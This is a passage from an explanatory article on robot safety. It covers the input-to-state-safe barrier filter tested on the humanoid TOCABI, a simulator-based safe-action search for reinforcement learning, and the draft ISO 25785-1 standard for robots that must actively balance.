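The filter is designed as if the joints move at the commanded speeds. A real robot deviates from them because of friction, errors in the modeled masses and outside pushes. The third layer is also designed to change the speeds when the commanded motion would tip the robot. Lee and colleagues treat the whole difference between commanded and actual joint speeds as a disturbance d of limited size.

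They add a term to the barrier condition. If q̇ is the list of ordered joint speeds, it must satisfy

∇h·q̇ ≥ −α·h + ‖∇h‖²/ε

where ε is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A smaller ε makes the filter more cautious.

If d is never larger than D, it can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h‖·D. Completing the square shows that ‖∇h‖²/ε − ‖∇h‖·D is never less than −ε·D²/4. The true rate is therefore at least −α·h − ε·D²/4, and a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 always satisfies

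h ≥ −ε·D²/(4α)

Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. Tracking errors may push the robot over its limit, but only by an amount that depends on their size. A smaller ε reduces that amount.

For a single joint approaching its limit with α = 10 and ε = 10, the added term is 0.1 radians per second. With perfect tracking, the joint halts 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) before the limit. If it moves towards the limit 0.05 radians per second faster than commanded, it halts 0.005 radians before it. With an error of 0.2 radians per second, it goes 0.01 radians past the limit, which is exactly the bound. Lowering α to 1 would be more cautious but would reduce the range of movement, since the joint would halt almost 6 degrees before its limit under perfect tracking.

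The engineer has to know D for the bound to be useful. Lee and colleagues instead start with small values of α and ε and raise them until the robot performs well enough. Small values help because of the inequality, but engineers have to test by experiment whether the chosen ones are small enough.

### What TOCABI did

Lee and colleagues first tested the filter in simulation. To imitate an inaccurate model, they made every part of the robot 20 per cent heavier than the controller assumed. They commanded the hands to trace circles that passed through the torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso, and the feet overlapped by more than 3 cm when the robot stepped sideways. The filter prevented both collisions.

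They repeated the hand test with different filters and values of α up to 50 per second and counted how many of the original path's collisions remained.

| Filter | Collisions remaining |
|---|---|
| Standard barrier | about 50% at every α |
| Exponential barrier in the torque layer, α above 20 | about 50% on average |
| Input-to-state safe barrier, ε = 10, α up to 30 | none |
| Input-to-state safe barrier, ε = 10, α of 35 or more | some |

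At high values of α, the commanded speeds jittered near the boundary, which caused the collisions in the last row. Larger values of ε also led to more collisions. At lower values of α, the hands strayed too far from their path with the exponential barrier, so Lee and colleagues left it out at those values.

The comparison omits a simpler remedy, a standard barrier with slightly enlarged collision shapes. This might also have removed many of the collisions, because for a single joint limit, the added term has the same effect as moving the limit inwards by 1/(α·ε).

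The controller's model put the real robot's mass at 96 kg, but a scale showed 102 kg. In the balance test, TOCABI shifted its weight over its left foot for 10 s and then raised its right foot by 15 cm. Meanwhile, its hands had to reach for points up to 60 cm from their starting positions in two directions. A nearly straight arm can require extreme joint speeds, so the filter kept each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder. Both hands followed their paths until they came close to this limit and then stayed within it. The centre of pressure remained under the left foot, which measures 15 by 30 cm.

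When Lee and colleagues removed the torques computed by the third layer and left only the joint feedback, the robot fell, since the hand limits alone do not help it balance.

In the teleoperation test, a person used virtual-reality equipment to control the robot's arms and had to move two paper cups past a box and into a basket. The robot located the box using markers attached to it. The filter represented the box as a sphere of radius 11.5 cm and the hand as a sphere of radius 6 cm. With ε = 30, the user steered the hand towards the box four times, and the filter diverted the hand each time.

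With ε = 50, the two spheres overlapped in all three attempts, by up to 8 cm. The box's sphere was larger than the box itself, but an overlap of 8 cm brings the hand's sphere within 3.5 cm of the centre of a box 10 cm wide. A moderate change in ε made the difference between four successes and three failures. Four successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a filter that failed half the time would still succeed four times in a row one time in 16.

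Simulated tests in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) suggest that a humanoid's collision filter that does well under normal conditions may not do well in harder ones.

### Safe actions from a simulator

TOCABI's filter needs formulas for how each joint affects each distance. The method in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs only a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action. It tests candidate actions in the simulator to find the boundary of the safe decision set.

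They score each state with a safety index φ, which is zero or negative when the state is safe. For a wheeled robot at a distance d from an obstacle, one version is

φ = σ + d_min − d − k·(rate of change of d)

Here d_min is the smallest distance allowed, σ is an extra margin, and k sets how much the approach speed counts. An action u in state x is safe if the simulated next state f(x, u) satisfies

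φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}

From a safe state, the action must lead to another safe state. From an unsafe one, it must lower φ by at least η or make the state safe.

The designer must choose k so that some action always passes this test. If the robot approaches at speed v and brakes at b, φ changes at the rate v − k·b, so full braking keeps φ from rising if k is at least v/b. For a top speed of 2 m/s and braking of 4 m/s², k must be at least 0.5 s. Even without σ, the robot must then keep 1 m from d_min at top speed, twice its stopping distance. If it acts only every 0.1 s, σ must exceed how much the gap can shrink in one step, which adds another 0.2 m. Applying the rule requires only the robot's limits on speed and acceleration, but the robot has to stay farther away than it needs to in order to stop.

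When the learner proposes an unsafe action, the algorithm searches for a nearby safe one:

1. Start at the proposed action and move away from it in several random directions, doubling the step each time, until a simulated action is safe.
2. Halve the interval between the last unsafe action and the safe one repeatedly to locate the boundary.
3. Among the safe actions found this way, use the one closest to the proposal.
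4. If no direction leads to a safe action, test an increasingly fine grid of actions until one is safe, then search along the line between it and the proposal.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the search always ends with a safe action and that the robot never leaves the safe set. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, the method had no safety violations and earned about 95 per cent as much reward as leading safe-learning methods.

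The proof concerns robots avoiding obstacles on a flat surface, with at most one obstacle close enough to matter at any time. It also assumes the robot's low-level controllers can produce any turn and acceleration within the stated limits. Zhao and colleagues do not analyse how accurate the simulator must be, and an action that is safe in an inaccurate simulator may be unsafe on the robot.

For a humanoid, φ could measure how far the capture point lies beyond the edge of the foot. A simulator could evaluate this index as easily as the distance to an obstacle. But someone would have to prove that a safe action always exists, including during steps, when the area under the feet changes abruptly. Ten values for each of TOCABI's 33 joints would also give a grid of 10³³ actions, far too many to search. Zhao and colleagues warn that the grid search can be too slow to run in real time even on the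 robots they studied, and they suggest parallel computing.

### A safety standard for robots that can fall

Industrial safety rules have largely assumed that a machine without power stays where it is. When the new project was proposed, no published ISO standard covered industrial mobile robots that have to balance, according to BSI, the British standards body. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots excludes industrial sites. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and likewise found that key safety standards are not keeping up with the technology.

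ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO, the international standards organisation, says a robot has "actively controlled stability" if it needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers bipeds, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that experts could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. The committee therefore grouped robots by whether they can fall when the power fails rather than by how many arms or legs they have.

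The project received formal approval in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part by February 2026. Franklin expected publication around May 2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. Work on a planned European version began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots and any robot whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications. The standard will be voluntary, but Franklin expects customers and regulators to make certification a practical requirement.
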